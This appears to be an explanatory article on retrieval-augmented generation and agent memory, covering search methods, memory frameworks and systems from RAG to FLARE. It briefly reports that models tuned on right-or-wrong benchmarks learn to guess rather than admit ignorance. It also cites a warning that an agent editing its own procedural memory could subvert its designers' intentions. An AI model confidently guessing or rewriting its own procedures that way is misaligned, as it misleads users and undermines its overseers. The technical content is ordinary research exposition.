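# Retrieval and External Memory in Language Agents

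## What do language agents lack that retrieval and memory can supply?

Retrieval and external memory give a language model information that it did not learn in training. A large language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text so far, and writes by choosing one token after another. Developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until its estimates fit a very large body of text. Anything the model can state about chemistry or French history without consulting a document comes from these weights, and researchers call this knowledge parametric memory. Non-parametric memory is knowledge stored outside the weights, where people or programs can search and edit it. A language agent is a model that also acts, for example by running searches or editing files, and it has the same limits as the underlying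 model.

### Knowledge in the weights

A model's weights stop changing when training ends, and its knowledge cutoff is the date at which the training text runs out. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a cutoff of June 2026 for every current Claude model, so none of them can answer questions about that autumn's news from its weights alone. The cutoff is approximate, because coverage of the last months varies by subject and older facts can be missing too.

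Some text was never in the training data. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a client's files and a product catalogue as examples. Further training on the missing text, known as fine-tuning, is often not a good solution. It requires access to the weights, which users of a closed model don't have. Its cost also grows with the amount of text, and it can damage the model's existing abilities.

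These gaps would do less harm if models reliably flagged them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

Kalai and colleagues' explanation starts with the first stage of training, in which the model learns to imitate a body of text. They consider using the model to sort a mix of statements, half valid and half random errors, by whether it gives each one a probability above some threshold. They prove that the model generates errors at least roughly twice as often as it missorts statements in this test. A model sorts spellings well because they follow patterns. Birthdays are harder because, for each person, 364 wrong dates look exactly as plausible as the right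 one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even when the text contains no mistakes.

Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an admission of ignorance. A random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 tries, so guessing scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Developers who tune a model for such tests therefore teach it to guess. A model that can search may find the right date, but when the search finds nothing, this grading still favours a guess.

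### The context window and the agent loop

Besides its weights, a model can draw on its context window, which Anthropic defines as all the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself. The current Claude models take in up to a million tokens, enough for several long novels but far less than a large company's files. Accuracy and recall also fall as the window fills, an effect that engineers call context rot.

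The context window is also temporary. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes language models as "stateless", meaning that they carry no information over from one call to the next. A chat seems continuous because the surrounding software resends the earlier messages with each new one. A new session starts with an empty transcript, and the model's weights retain nothing from the old one. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a debugging assistant that works on one codebase with no external memory. Every Monday it rediscovers the directory layout, rereads the same introductory file and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

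An agent depends on the context window more heavily than a chatbot does, because each step of its work adds text to the window. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. The model first writes some reasoning (it needs the error message) and then names an action (run the test). The harness, the software around the model, carries out the action and puts the output into the window as an observation. The model reads the error, reasons again and opens the file that caused it. This cycle of reasoning, action and observation repeats until the model delivers its result. The actions can include searching and writing notes to a file that remains after the session ends.

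### How a search system finds text

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2020, finds relevant text in a store and gives it to the model before or while it writes. Most of the search methods come from older work on search engines.

Documents are usually too long to give the model whole, so the system first cuts them into chunks. The simplest method puts a fixed number of tokens in each chunk, with some overlap between neighbours. Tang and colleagues call this fast and predictable, but it can split a thought across two chunks, and the system must make the cuts before it receives any questions. The system then builds an index, a form of the chunks that is quick to search.

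Lexical retrieval matches words. Its standard scoring rule, BM25, adds up a contribution from each query word that a chunk contains. Words that are rare in the collection contribute more, so in a search for an error code and the word "timeout", the code will dominate the score. Each repetition of a word adds less than the last, and BM25 lowers the scores of long chunks because they are more likely to contain any given word. Tang and colleagues consider lexical search the safer choice for identifiers, proper names and snippets of code, and they cite one comparison in which off-the-shelf BM25 outperformed three popular dense retrievers. Lexical search fails on paraphrase, so a chunk that mentions only "automobiles" scores zero for the query "cars".

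Dense retrieval addresses that failure. A neural network turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same with the query. The system compares two embeddings by their dot product, which it computes by multiplying the numbers position by position and adding the results. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but with toy embeddings of two, a query at (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 against a chunk at (0.8, 0.2), and 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 against one at (0.1, 0.9). The search is fast because the system computes the chunks' embeddings in advance, but this also makes it less precise, because the network never processes a query and a chunk together.

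Either method returns the k chunks with the highest scores, called the top k results. A reranker, usually a slower model that reads the query together with the candidates, can then reorder them. This would take far too long for a million chunks but is practical for a hundred. The first search has to find the right chunk, and the reranker has to move it near the top so that only a few chunks need to enter the context window.

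Lexical and dense retrieval tend to fail on different queries, so many systems run both. Their scores are on unrelated scales, however, and adding a BM25 score to a dot product means little without some calibration. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, avoid the problem by throwing the scores away and keeping only the positions. For a text d, with r(d) its position in ranking r, the fused score is

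RRF(d) = Σ 1 / (k + r(d)),

where the sum runs over all the rankings and k is a constant, set to 60. (This k has nothing to do with the k in "top k".) A text that one retriever ranks 1st and the other ranks 10th scores 1/61 + 1/70 = 0.0307. A text that both rank 3rd scores 2/63 = 0.0317 and wins. The constant does the work here. With k at zero the scores would be 1.1 and 0.67, and a single first place would beat moderate agreement. Cormack and colleagues included it to limit the damage from one system that ranks a bad text highly.

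In their experiments, fusion beat the best individual ranking and two other methods of combining rankings by 4 to 5% on average. They chose 60 in a pilot that combined 30 rankings, and found that nearby values worked about as well. Hybrid search normally combines only two rankings, so 60 is better treated as a workable convention than as an optimum.

### Four kinds of memory

This kind of search system can retrieve text from an encyclopedia or from the agent's own records, if any have been written. Sumers and colleagues proposed a framework for such records called CoALA. They took its categories from psychology by way of Soar, an older AI system modelled on human cognition. CoALA has four kinds of memory, and a coding agent can have all of them.

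Working memory holds what matters to the current decision, such as the user's request, the open file and the latest error message. Du equates it with the context window. Sumers and colleagues define it more broadly, as a data structure that persists between calls and that the harness uses to assemble each input to the model. Episodic memory holds records of experiences, such as a log entry noting that Friday's fix crashed the build.

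Semantic memory holds facts about the world and about the agent itself. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a developer can note in a plain text file which directory holds a project's API handlers, and the agent reads that file at the start of every session. Procedural memory holds ways of doing things. For a coding agent, this might be a routine for publishing a release, which Claude Code would keep as a "skill", a set of instructions that loads only when a task calls for it. Sumers and colleagues also count the agent's program code and the model's weights as procedural memory, though the weights are an awkward fit because they also contain many facts. They warn that letting an agent write to its procedural memory is much riskier than letting it record facts or episodes, because a bad entry can introduce bugs or allow the agent to subvert its designers' intentions.

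It can also be hard to distinguish an agent's memory from the outside world. Sumers and colleagues ask whether an agent that consults Wikipedia is remembering or looking something up, and they decide by who controls the content. They treat the live site as part of the environment because strangers can change it at any moment, but they count an offline copy that only the agent may edit as memory.

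These systems resemble human memory less than the vocabulary suggests. People turn repeated experiences into general knowledge without trying to. An agent might log that a user corrected the date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, yet never infer that this user prefers the day first. Du finds that this step, consolidation, is rarely automatic and that most systems need an explicit prompt or a hand-written trigger. Forgetting is not automatic either. For example, Claude Code's memory files stay unchanged until the user or the agent edits or deletes them.

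*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) makes a related criticism of CoALA. It argues that a research finding should stand until better evidence replaces it, while the memory of a user's correction from yesterday should fade unless it becomes a lasting habit. CoALA puts the two in differently named stores but does not give them different rules for updating or decay. In *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) go further and treat short-term and long-term memory as two patterns of use within a single store.

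A stored note affects an agent only if its text reaches the context window. Claude Code keeps an index of the notes it has written. At the start of a session, it loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of that index, whichever limit comes first, and it has to open the detailed notes when it needs them. Notes in the context window can influence the model's output but don't determine it, and Anthropic cautions that if two instructions conflict, the model may follow either.

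### Writing, managing and reading

What an agent needs, then, is a process that keeps its records useful. Du describes one as a loop of writing, managing and reading, in two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

The first line covers reading. At step t the agent receives an input x, such as a user's message or the output of a tool. R searches the memory M for records relevant to x, and the model π chooses an action a based on the input, the retrieved records and its current goals g. The second line covers writing and managing. U produces the next state of the memory from the current state, the input, the action, the feedback o from the environment and any signal r of success or failure.

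A memory system could simply append every event to a log, but Du argues that a well-designed one does more, such as merging duplicates, resolving contradictions and sometimes deleting entries. This upkeep can also happen between tasks. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a scheduled process called "dreaming", which reviews past sessions and stored memories for patterns such as recurring mistakes. Developers can let it change the memory directly or inspect its changes first.

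For the debugging assistant, writing means recording on Friday that a particular fix crashed the build. Managing might mean merging that record with two earlier ones about the same module, and reading means finding the merged record on Monday before trying the fix again. Because the agent's actions affect what it records, and its records affect what it does next, an error in one can carry over to the other. If the agent records on Friday that the database caused a crash that began in the cache, it will start in the wrong place on Monday and may repeat the mistake in its new notes.

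## How did the 2020 retrieval-augmented generation model work, and what did later systems keep?

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the model that gave retrieval-augmented generation its name. The model searches a fixed copy of Wikipedia and answers from what it finds, without writing anything back. It was built mostly from existing parts. Later systems replaced nearly all of those parts but kept the basic arrangement, in which a search picks a few passages from a store of plain text and a generator reads them.

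### What came before

Memory networks, introduced in 2014, gave a neural network an external memory. The network read from it using attention, which scores every stored item against the current input and blends the items in proportion to their scores. Researchers trained these systems from scratch for specific tasks, and some of the memories held only vectors that people could not interpret. Lewis and colleagues compare their Wikipedia index to these memories, but the index consists of raw text, which people can read and edit.

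A memory of millions of passages needs a search component, which is hard to train if nobody has marked which passage answers which question. In *REALM*, Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained it without such labels, using a fill-in-the-blank task. They hid names and dates in ordinary sentences and trained a model to recover them with the help of retrieved passages. In one example, the hidden word was "Fermat" in a sentence about 3 being a Fermat prime. BERT, a Google language model without retrieval, gave the correct word a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴. REALM retrieved a passage about 257, another Fermat prime, and gave the correct word a probability of 0.129.

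During training, the relevance score of each passage moves in proportion to

r(z) = [p(y|z,x) / p(y|x) − 1] · p(z|x),

where x is the sentence with the gap, y the hidden text and z the passage. The term p(z|x) is the probability that the search assigns to the passage, and p(y|x) is the probability of the right answer averaged over all passages. Suppose that this average is 0.3 and that the search gives a passage a probability of 0.2. If the right answer has a probability of 0.6 with that passage, r is (2 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.2 and the passage's score goes up. If it has only 0.15, r is −0.1 and the score goes down. The search improves in this way without any labels.

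The method takes a lot of computation, because every change to the network that embeds the passages makes the stored embeddings out of date. REALM re-embedded its 13 million passages about every 500 training steps. When Guu and colleagues did this 30 times less often, accuracy on a question-answering benchmark fell from 38.2% to 28.7%. They also faced a cold-start problem. If the first retrieved passages are useless, the model learns to ignore them, and the search component gets no signal to improve from. To avoid this, they first trained the search component on an easier task, finding the document that a given sentence came from.

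Two months later, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, got slightly better answers by training a retriever on ordinary labelled examples. The retriever, DPR, uses one BERT network to turn questions into vectors and another to do the same for passages, then ranks passages by the dot product of their vectors with the question's. In each batch of 128 training questions, the correct passage for one question also serves as a wrong passage for the other 127. Each question also has a harder wrong passage that shares many of its words but lacks the answer. Training raises the correct passage's score relative to all these wrong passages.

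Karpukhin and colleagues tested DPR on Natural Questions, a benchmark of real Google queries with short answers in Wikipedia. DPR's top 20 passages contained the answer for 78.4% of the questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25, and DPR needed only 1,000 labelled training examples to outperform BM25. On SQuAD, another benchmark, BM25 did better, with 68.8% to DPR's 63.2%. The SQuAD question writers could see the passages and reused their wording, which favours BM25's word matching.

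### Inside the 2020 model

Lewis and colleagues kept DPR's two encoders but replaced its reader, which could only copy a span of text from a passage. They used BART instead, a model with about 400 million parameters that writes its output token by token.

Before any question arrives, the system cuts the December 2018 English Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and stores an embedding of each. The embeddings took up about 100 gigabytes of memory, or 36 after compression. When a user asks a question x, such as who wrote *The Sun Also Rises*, the BERT query encoder turns it into a vector, and an approximate search finds the passages whose embeddings have the largest dot products with that vector. The system exponentiates these dot products and scales them to add up to 1, which gives each retrieved passage z a weight p(z|x). BART then processes the question joined to each passage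 separately. With five passages, it makes five predictions for the next token, each based on the question and one passage.

The system has to combine these predictions into a probability for a whole answer y, and Lewis and colleagues tried two ways. RAG-Sequence assumes that a single passage accounts for the entire answer:

p(y|x) ≈ Σ_z p(z|x) ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

For each passage, it multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens together, and then it averages the products using the passage weights. RAG-Token averages first, at every token, and multiplies afterwards:

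p(y|x) ≈ ∏ᵢ Σ_z p(z|x) p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

Both formulas are approximations because the sums cover only the top k passages.

RAG-Sequence and RAG-Token can assign different probabilities to the same answer. For example, consider a two-token answer and two passages with weights 0.6 and 0.4. If the first passage gives the tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.1 and 0.9, RAG-Sequence assigns the answer a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. RAG-Token assigns it (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) × (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.58 × 0.42 ≈ 0.24. Neither passage supports the whole answer, so RAG-Sequence scores it poorly under both, while RAG-Token can draw on one passage for the first token and the other for the second. RAG-Sequence assigns the higher probability when one passage supports the whole answer. If the first passage gives both tokens 0.9 and the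 second gives both 0.1, the probability is about 0.49 under RAG-Sequence and 0.34 under RAG-Token.

This mixing of passages shows up in one of the paper's tasks, writing clues for the quiz show Jeopardy. For the answer "Hemingway", RAG-Token wrote a clue that mentioned both *The Sun Also Rises* and *A Farewell to Arms*. One passage dominated when the model began the first title and another when it began the second, but no passage stood out after the first token of each title. BART without retrieval also completed the first title when given the words "The Sun", so the titles were evidently in its weights already and the passages helped the model produce them. Human judges compared 452 pairs of clues and found the RAG-Token clue more factual in 42.7% of cases and the clue from BART alone more factual in 7.1%.

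RAG-Token is also simpler to run. It produces one averaged distribution for each token, so standard text generation works unchanged. RAG-Sequence has to generate candidate answers from each passage separately and then score them under the other passages, which becomes slow for long outputs.

### Training with the document encoder frozen

Training needs only questions and their answers. For each pair, the system retrieves 5 or 10 passages, computes the probability of the known answer and adjusts its weights to reduce −log p(y|x). As in REALM, this raises a passage's retrieval probability if the passage makes the answer more likely than the others do. Training updates BART and the query encoder, so it can move a question's embedding closer to those of useful passages. The document encoder stays frozen, so the 21 million stored passage embeddings remain valid throughout.

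Lewis and colleagues found they could do without REALM's compute-intensive index refreshes. However, their retriever, DPR, had an advantage because it had already learned from labelled passages for two of the benchmarks.

Joint training sometimes failed. In preliminary experiments on tasks such as story writing, the search component "collapsed" and returned the same passages regardless of the input. BART learned to ignore them, and the system did no better than BART alone. Lewis and colleagues suggest this may have happened because stories have a less explicit need for facts, or because longer outputs may give the search component a weaker training signal.

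### What the experiments found

On Natural Questions, RAG-Sequence answered 44.5% of the questions correctly, counting only exact matches with an accepted answer. DPR with its copying reader scored 41.5%. The best "closed-book" system, a version of Google's T5 that answered from its weights alone, scored 36.6%. That T5 had 11 billion weights, and Lewis and colleagues trained about 516 million. But their system also needed its index. On the standard test set of TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, DPR scored slightly higher than RAG-Sequence, 57.9% to 56.8%.

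Lewis and colleagues measured how much the search contributed by running the system with DPR frozen entirely, and again with BM25 in its place. The FEVER task, in the last column, is to classify whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or does not settle it. The scores are percentage accuracy on development data, so they differ slightly from the test scores.

| Search component | Natural Questions, RAG-Sequence | Natural Questions, RAG-Token | FEVER |
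|---|---|---|---|
| DPR, query encoder trained with BART | 44.0 | 43.5 | 74.5 |
| DPR, frozen | 41.2 | 37.8 | 72.9 |
| BM25 | 31.8 | 29.7 | 75.1 |

Training the query encoder helped on both benchmarks. Switching to BM25 lowered scores by 12 to 14 points on Natural Questions but raised them slightly on FEVER, probably because FEVER's claims centre on named people and things that word matching finds easily. The comparison on Natural Questions also favours DPR somewhat, since it had been trained on labelled passages for that benchmark.

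The 2020 model correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. A system that copies its answers from the passages would get all of these wrong, but BART could sometimes infer the answer from a clue or supply it from its weights. This raises the score but makes those answers harder to check, since no retrieved passage states them.

The best evidence that the answers depended on the store comes from swapping it. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leaders' positions, such as President of Peru, that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked the same trained model, with its weights unchanged, who held each position, first using a Wikipedia index from 2016 and then one from 2018. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. When the dates didn't match,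 accuracy fell to 12% (2018 index, 2016 leaders) and 4% (2016 index, 2018 leaders). About three answers in ten were wrong even with the right index, so how well new text updates the system also depends on how well the system finds and reads that text.

### Where retrieved text can enter a model

The 2020 model feeds each retrieved passage into BART's input separately and averages the resulting predictions. Researchers had already tried adding retrieved information at a different point in the model, and they later tried several others.

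Retrieved text can have its effect as late as the model's final probabilities. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, ran a finished language model once over a large text. For every position they stored the model's internal vector for the preceding context, together with the word that came next. Their system, kNN-LM, looks up the stored contexts nearest to the current one and turns the words that followed them into a second probability distribution, in which closer contexts count for more. It then mixes the two distributions:

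p(y|x) = λ p_kNN(y|x) + (1 − λ) p_LM(y|x)

With λ at 0.25, a rare name with probability 0.8 among the neighbours and 0.1 in the model gets a combined probability of 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275.

Khandelwal and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. Adding the store lowered perplexity on a benchmark of Wikipedia text from 18.65 to 16.12, even though the store contained only the model's own training text. A larger store could also replace training on more text. A model trained on 100 million tokens that searched a store of 3 billion reached 13.73, while a model trained on all 3 billion reached a worse 15.17. Giving a Wikipedia model a store of books lowered its perplexity on books from 34.84 to 20.47, though a model trained on books reached 11.89.

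Only part of this benefit comes from remembering text. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) found that combining two of the model's internal representations recovers 55% of the improvement without retrieval. Mixing probabilities also limits what the model can do with the retrieved text, because most of the network never processes it.

Izacard and Grave (2020) introduced a method called Fusion-in-Decoder in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*. It is designed for models with an encoder that reads text and a decoder that writes it. The encoder processes the question with each passage separately, and the decoder then attends to all the results at once. A single prediction can therefore draw on a date in one passage and a name in another, whereas the retrieval-augmented generation model could only average the predictions from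 each passage.

Encoding the passages separately also saves much computation. Attention within a text compares every token with every other, so the work grows with the square of the length. A hundred passages of 250 tokens would need 625 million comparisons as one text but 6.25 million as separate texts. Izacard and Grave could therefore use 100 passages per question, and going from 10 to 100 added 3.5 points on Natural Questions. Readers that copy their answers from a passage mostly stop improving at 10 to 20 passages. The larger version of Fusion-in-Decoder, with 770 million weights, scored 51.4%.

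The same method still scored 44.1% with BM25 as its search component, almost matching the 2020 model, which used a trained retriever. The two results aren't strictly comparable because Izacard and Grave's reader was larger and received more passages. But they suggest that BM25 did poorly in the 2020 experiments partly because of how that model used its passages.

RETRO, introduced in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021), is a language model with retrieval built into its middle layers. It divides text into chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk, it finds similar chunks in a database, along with the text that followed them in their original documents, and extra attention layers let the model use this material while writing the next chunk. The search uses a frozen BERT and stores one vector per chunk, whereas kNN-LM stores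 one per token. For the 4 billion tokens of Wikipedia, this reduces the index from 15 terabytes to 215 gigabytes. RETRO's full database had about 1.75 trillion tokens.

A RETRO model with 7.5 billion weights performed comparably to GPT-3, a model 25 times its size, on a large, varied collection of text. Borgeaud and colleagues caution that some gains come from copying. RETRO's perplexity on the Wikipedia benchmark used for kNN-LM fell as low as 3.92, partly because the database contained text that overlapped with the test. Retrieval did not help on mathematics exercises or chat logs. On Natural Questions, RETRO did worse than Fusion-in-Decoder and stopped improving beyond 20 retrieved passages. Borgeaud and colleagues suspected that it relied too little on the retrieved text.

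RETRO's layers can also be added to a model that has already been trained. Borgeaud and colleagues froze the original weights and trained only the new weights, which made up under 10% of the total in their largest model. This took 3% as many text sequences as the original training, and the resulting model performed almost as well as a RETRO trained from scratch.

In *Atlas*, Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022) returned to Fusion-in-Decoder and pre-trained the retriever and the reader together. One of their training methods ranks passages by how probable each makes the correct answer, much as REALM did. Atlas had 11 billion weights and, with only 64 example questions, scored 42.4% on Natural Questions, almost 3 points more than PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights. With the full training set and a Wikipedia index, it scored 64.0%.

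Atlas could also keep the 2020 model's shortcut of freezing the document encoder. Izacard and colleagues estimated that regularly re-embedding 37 million passages would add about 30% to the computation needed for training. When they adapted Atlas to a new task with few examples, freezing the encoder usually had little effect on accuracy and sometimes improved it slightly.

The Atlas paper repeated the index swap on a larger scale, with 806 test questions whose answers differed between 2017 and 2020, such as which football club Theo Walcott played for. After training on 2017 answers, Atlas gave the correct 2017 answer to 57.7% of the questions with a 2017 index. With a 2020 index and no further training, it gave the correct 2020 answer to 53.1%, compared with 1.5% with the old index. A T5 model of the same size without retrieval scored 12.1% on 2017 answers and 2.9% on 2020 answers. But more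 recent text does not always raise the score. On Natural Questions, whose answers date from around 2018, Atlas scored 64.0% with Wikipedia text from December 2018 and 59.6% with text from December 2021.

### Why the prompt became the default

Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, put retrieved documents in front of the text that the language model was continuing, without adding layers or training the model further. They found large gains across model sizes and types of text. Standard retrievers were enough to produce these gains, though adapting the ranking to the task helped further.

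REALM and the 2020 model already joined each passage to the question in the input. Both required training the reader to use the passages, and both processed each passage separately. A modern language model can take several passages in one prompt without further training and relate them to each other through its ordinary attention.

Putting retrieved text in the prompt is practical mainly because it works with closed models. Mixing distributions, as kNN-LM does, requires the model's output probabilities, and adding layers, as RETRO does, requires its weights, which users of a closed model don't have. The same store also keeps working when its owner switches to a newer model, whereas a specially built reader would need retraining. Tang and colleagues point out that developers can add a reranker to an existing system at any time, but must make any changes to the architecture or weights before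 the first question arrives.

Putting retrieved passages in the prompt adds computation. Izacard and colleagues decided against combining them into one long input for Atlas in 2022 because computation grows quadratically with input length. Longer context windows have since made such inputs practical, but the model must still reprocess a passage each time it is retrieved for a new question, unless the system stores some of the earlier work.

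### What deeper fusion offers now

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 tries to avoid that repeated processing. As a transformer (the type of network behind these models) reads a text, it computes two vectors for each token in every layer, a key and a value, which later tokens use in attention. *A³* (2025) stores these vectors on disk for each document, so the model doesn't have to recompute them each time the document is used. In an ordinary prompt, the tokens of a second document attend to those of the first, but vectors computed separately for each document lack these connections. *A³* restores the correct token positions, then uses the question to select the most important tokens and recovers the missing attention for them.

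*FuseRAG* (2026) gives the model evidence in two forms, as text in the prompt and as stored internal representations that feed directly into the decoder's attention. The representations don't depend on the question, so the system can reuse them whenever a later question retrieves the same evidence. Fusion-in-Decoder couldn't do this, because its encoder read every passage together with the question. However, *FuseRAG* requires training the evidence encoder and the decoder to work with these representations.

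Other methods shorten the evidence. Tang and colleagues describe xRAG, which compresses a whole passage into a single token, and REFRAG, which represents chunks as compact embeddings and uses a learned rule to choose which ones to expand. P-RAG instead trains a small set of weight changes for each document and merges them into the model when that document is retrieved. The evidence then takes up no room in the context window, but the method needs full access to the weights and a great deal of storage.

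*Retrieval from Within* (2026) questions whether a separate search component is necessary. Attention already selects information by its relevance to a query, so a single encoder-decoder model might be able to find its own evidence and answer from it. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) examines how much knowledge a model should store during pre-training. It treats REALM, RETRO and Atlas as signs that an external store can hold some of the facts that would otherwise have to go into the weights.

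Nearly all of these methods require control over the model's internals, so they mainly suit organisations that run their own models and often retrieve the same documents. They reduce the computation needed to use evidence, or let a model use it more fully, but they don't by themselves enable the model to detect when the evidence is inadequate.

### One search and no second look

The 2020 model could not reject the passages it retrieved. Its passage weights always added up to 1, so five irrelevant passages received the same total weight as five relevant ones. REALM had included an empty "null document" that could take this weight when retrieval was unnecessary. Lewis and colleagues tried three versions of the idea, saw no improvement and left it out. On one benchmark, they noticed that the model had learned to retrieve the same set of passages for questions that retrieval was unlikely to help.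 This gave it a way to avoid relying on retrieval for a type of question, but not to evaluate a particular passage and look for a better one.

The 2020 model also couldn't search twice. Tang and colleagues note that a system that retrieves only once can't recover from a bad first query, and one that generates only once can't request more evidence. RETRO searches repeatedly, but it does so at fixed intervals of 64 tokens and always uses the text it has just processed as the query.

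Some questions need a search that depends on the result of an earlier one. Suppose a user asks where the author of *The Sun Also Rises* went to school. The search would probably return passages about the novel that name Hemingway but don't mention his education. BART could write "Hemingway", but it couldn't run a second search with that name.

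## How does a model decide when to search and what to ask?

Researchers call a question multi-hop if, like the one about Hemingway's schooling, it needs a second search based on the result of the first. *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" Lost Gravity is a roller coaster, and its Wikipedia article doesn't mention the country. A reader has to find out first that Mack Rides built it, and then that Mack Rides is a German company.

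A designer can program the second search in advance or leave it to the model, and Tang and colleagues classify systems by this difference. In a pipeline, the designer fixes the steps, which may include a loop. In agentic retrieval, the model chooses at run time whether to search, what to search for and how often. Liang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning RAG via System 1 or System 2*, similarly distinguish "predefined" from "agentic" systems, but some systems are hard to place. They count Self-RAG as predefined because a fixed procedure governs what happens around each search request, even though the model makes the requests itself.

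The next five methods date from 2022 and 2023. Their scores are outdated because newer models have long surpassed the ones tested, but their mechanisms still explain what an agent does when it searches.

### IRCoT: each sentence becomes a query

Trivedi and colleagues' method, IRCoT, builds on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. IRCoT first searches with the question and gives the results to the model, which writes one sentence of reasoning. In the example, this might be "Mack Rides built Lost Gravity." The system uses that sentence as its next query and adds the new paragraphs to the ones it already has. Because the query now contains the company's name, BM25 can find the company's article, and the model can write a second sentence that places Mack Rides in Germany. The loop ends when the model writes "answer is" or reaches eight steps.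 The model then answers the question afresh, using the collected paragraphs (at most 15).

The model's words determine each query, but the designer programmed the system to search after every sentence, even if it already has all the evidence it needs.

Trivedi and colleagues compared IRCoT with a single BM25 search on four multi-hop benchmarks. With GPT-3 as the model, IRCoT found 11 to 23 percentage points more of the needed paragraphs. Answers also improved on three of the benchmarks, as measured by F1, which scores the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. F1 rose by 13.2 points on 2WikiMultihopQA and by 7.1 points on both HotpotQA and MuSiQue. It didn't rise on the fourth, IIRC, although IRCoT found 21 points more of the needed paragraphs there. GPT-3 scored about as well on IIRC with no search, so its parameters probably already held many of the facts.

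Better searching also made up for a smaller model on three of the benchmarks. A model with 3 billion weights using IRCoT outperformed GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights but searched only once. However, IRCoT requires a separate call to the model for every sentence of reasoning.

### ReAct: the model picks its next action

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the model control of the agent loop described earlier, which cycles through thoughts, actions and observations. A thought is text the model writes for its own use, and it changes nothing outside the context window. To answer questions, the model could search for a Wikipedia page by name and get the first five sentences, look up a word on that page, or finish with an answer.

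On the roller-coaster question, the model might first write that it needs the manufacturer and search for "Lost Gravity". The harness returns the opening of that page as an observation. If that text mentions Mack Rides, the model can write a thought that it now needs the company's country, then search for "Mack Rides". If a page doesn't exist, the harness returns five similar titles, and the model can try one of them. The model chooses how many searches to make, within the harness's limit of seven steps on HotpotQA.

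Yao and colleagues used six worked examples in the prompt to teach Google's PaLM to alternate between written thoughts and actions such as searches, a method they called ReAct. On HotpotQA, ReAct answered 27.4% of questions exactly, slightly fewer than the 29.4% for chain-of-thought reasoning without search. On FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, ReAct scored higher, at 60.9% compared with 56.3%. With only the actions and no thoughts, the scores fell to 25.7% on HotpotQA and 58.9% on FEVER.

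To see why search hadn't helped more on HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers from each method. Invented facts accounted for 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, including cases where the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. Another 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful. The search tool was deliberately weak, so this figure is a poor guide to how often searches would fail with a good search engine.

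*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) questions whether ReAct works because it alternates thoughts and actions. It attributes ReAct's performance on planning tasks such as AlfWorld, a text game set in a household, to the close similarity between the worked examples and the task. Small changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, hurt performance. These weren't search tasks, so the result doesn't overturn the FEVER comparison, but it is a reason not to attribute too much of ReAct's performance to the written thoughts.

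### FLARE: search when the draft looks uncertain

IRCoT searches with the sentence the model has just written. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) argues that the sentence the model is about to write is a better query. Its method, FLARE, starts with a search on the user's question. It then has the model draft the next sentence without the retrieved documents and checks the probability the model gave each token. If any token's probability is below a threshold θ, the system searches and has the model write the sentence again using the results. Otherwise, it accepts the draft.

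Suppose the model drafts "Lost Gravity was built by Intamin", which names the wrong company, and gives "Intamin" a probability of 0.3. The system searches because this is below its threshold of 0.5. Using the whole draft as the query could bring back pages about Intamin, so FLARE either removes the low-probability tokens from the query or asks another model to write a question that the doubtful words would answer, such as "Who built Lost Gravity?" After correcting the first sentence, the model might draft "Mack Rides is a German company" with high confidence, and the system would accept that sentence without a second search.

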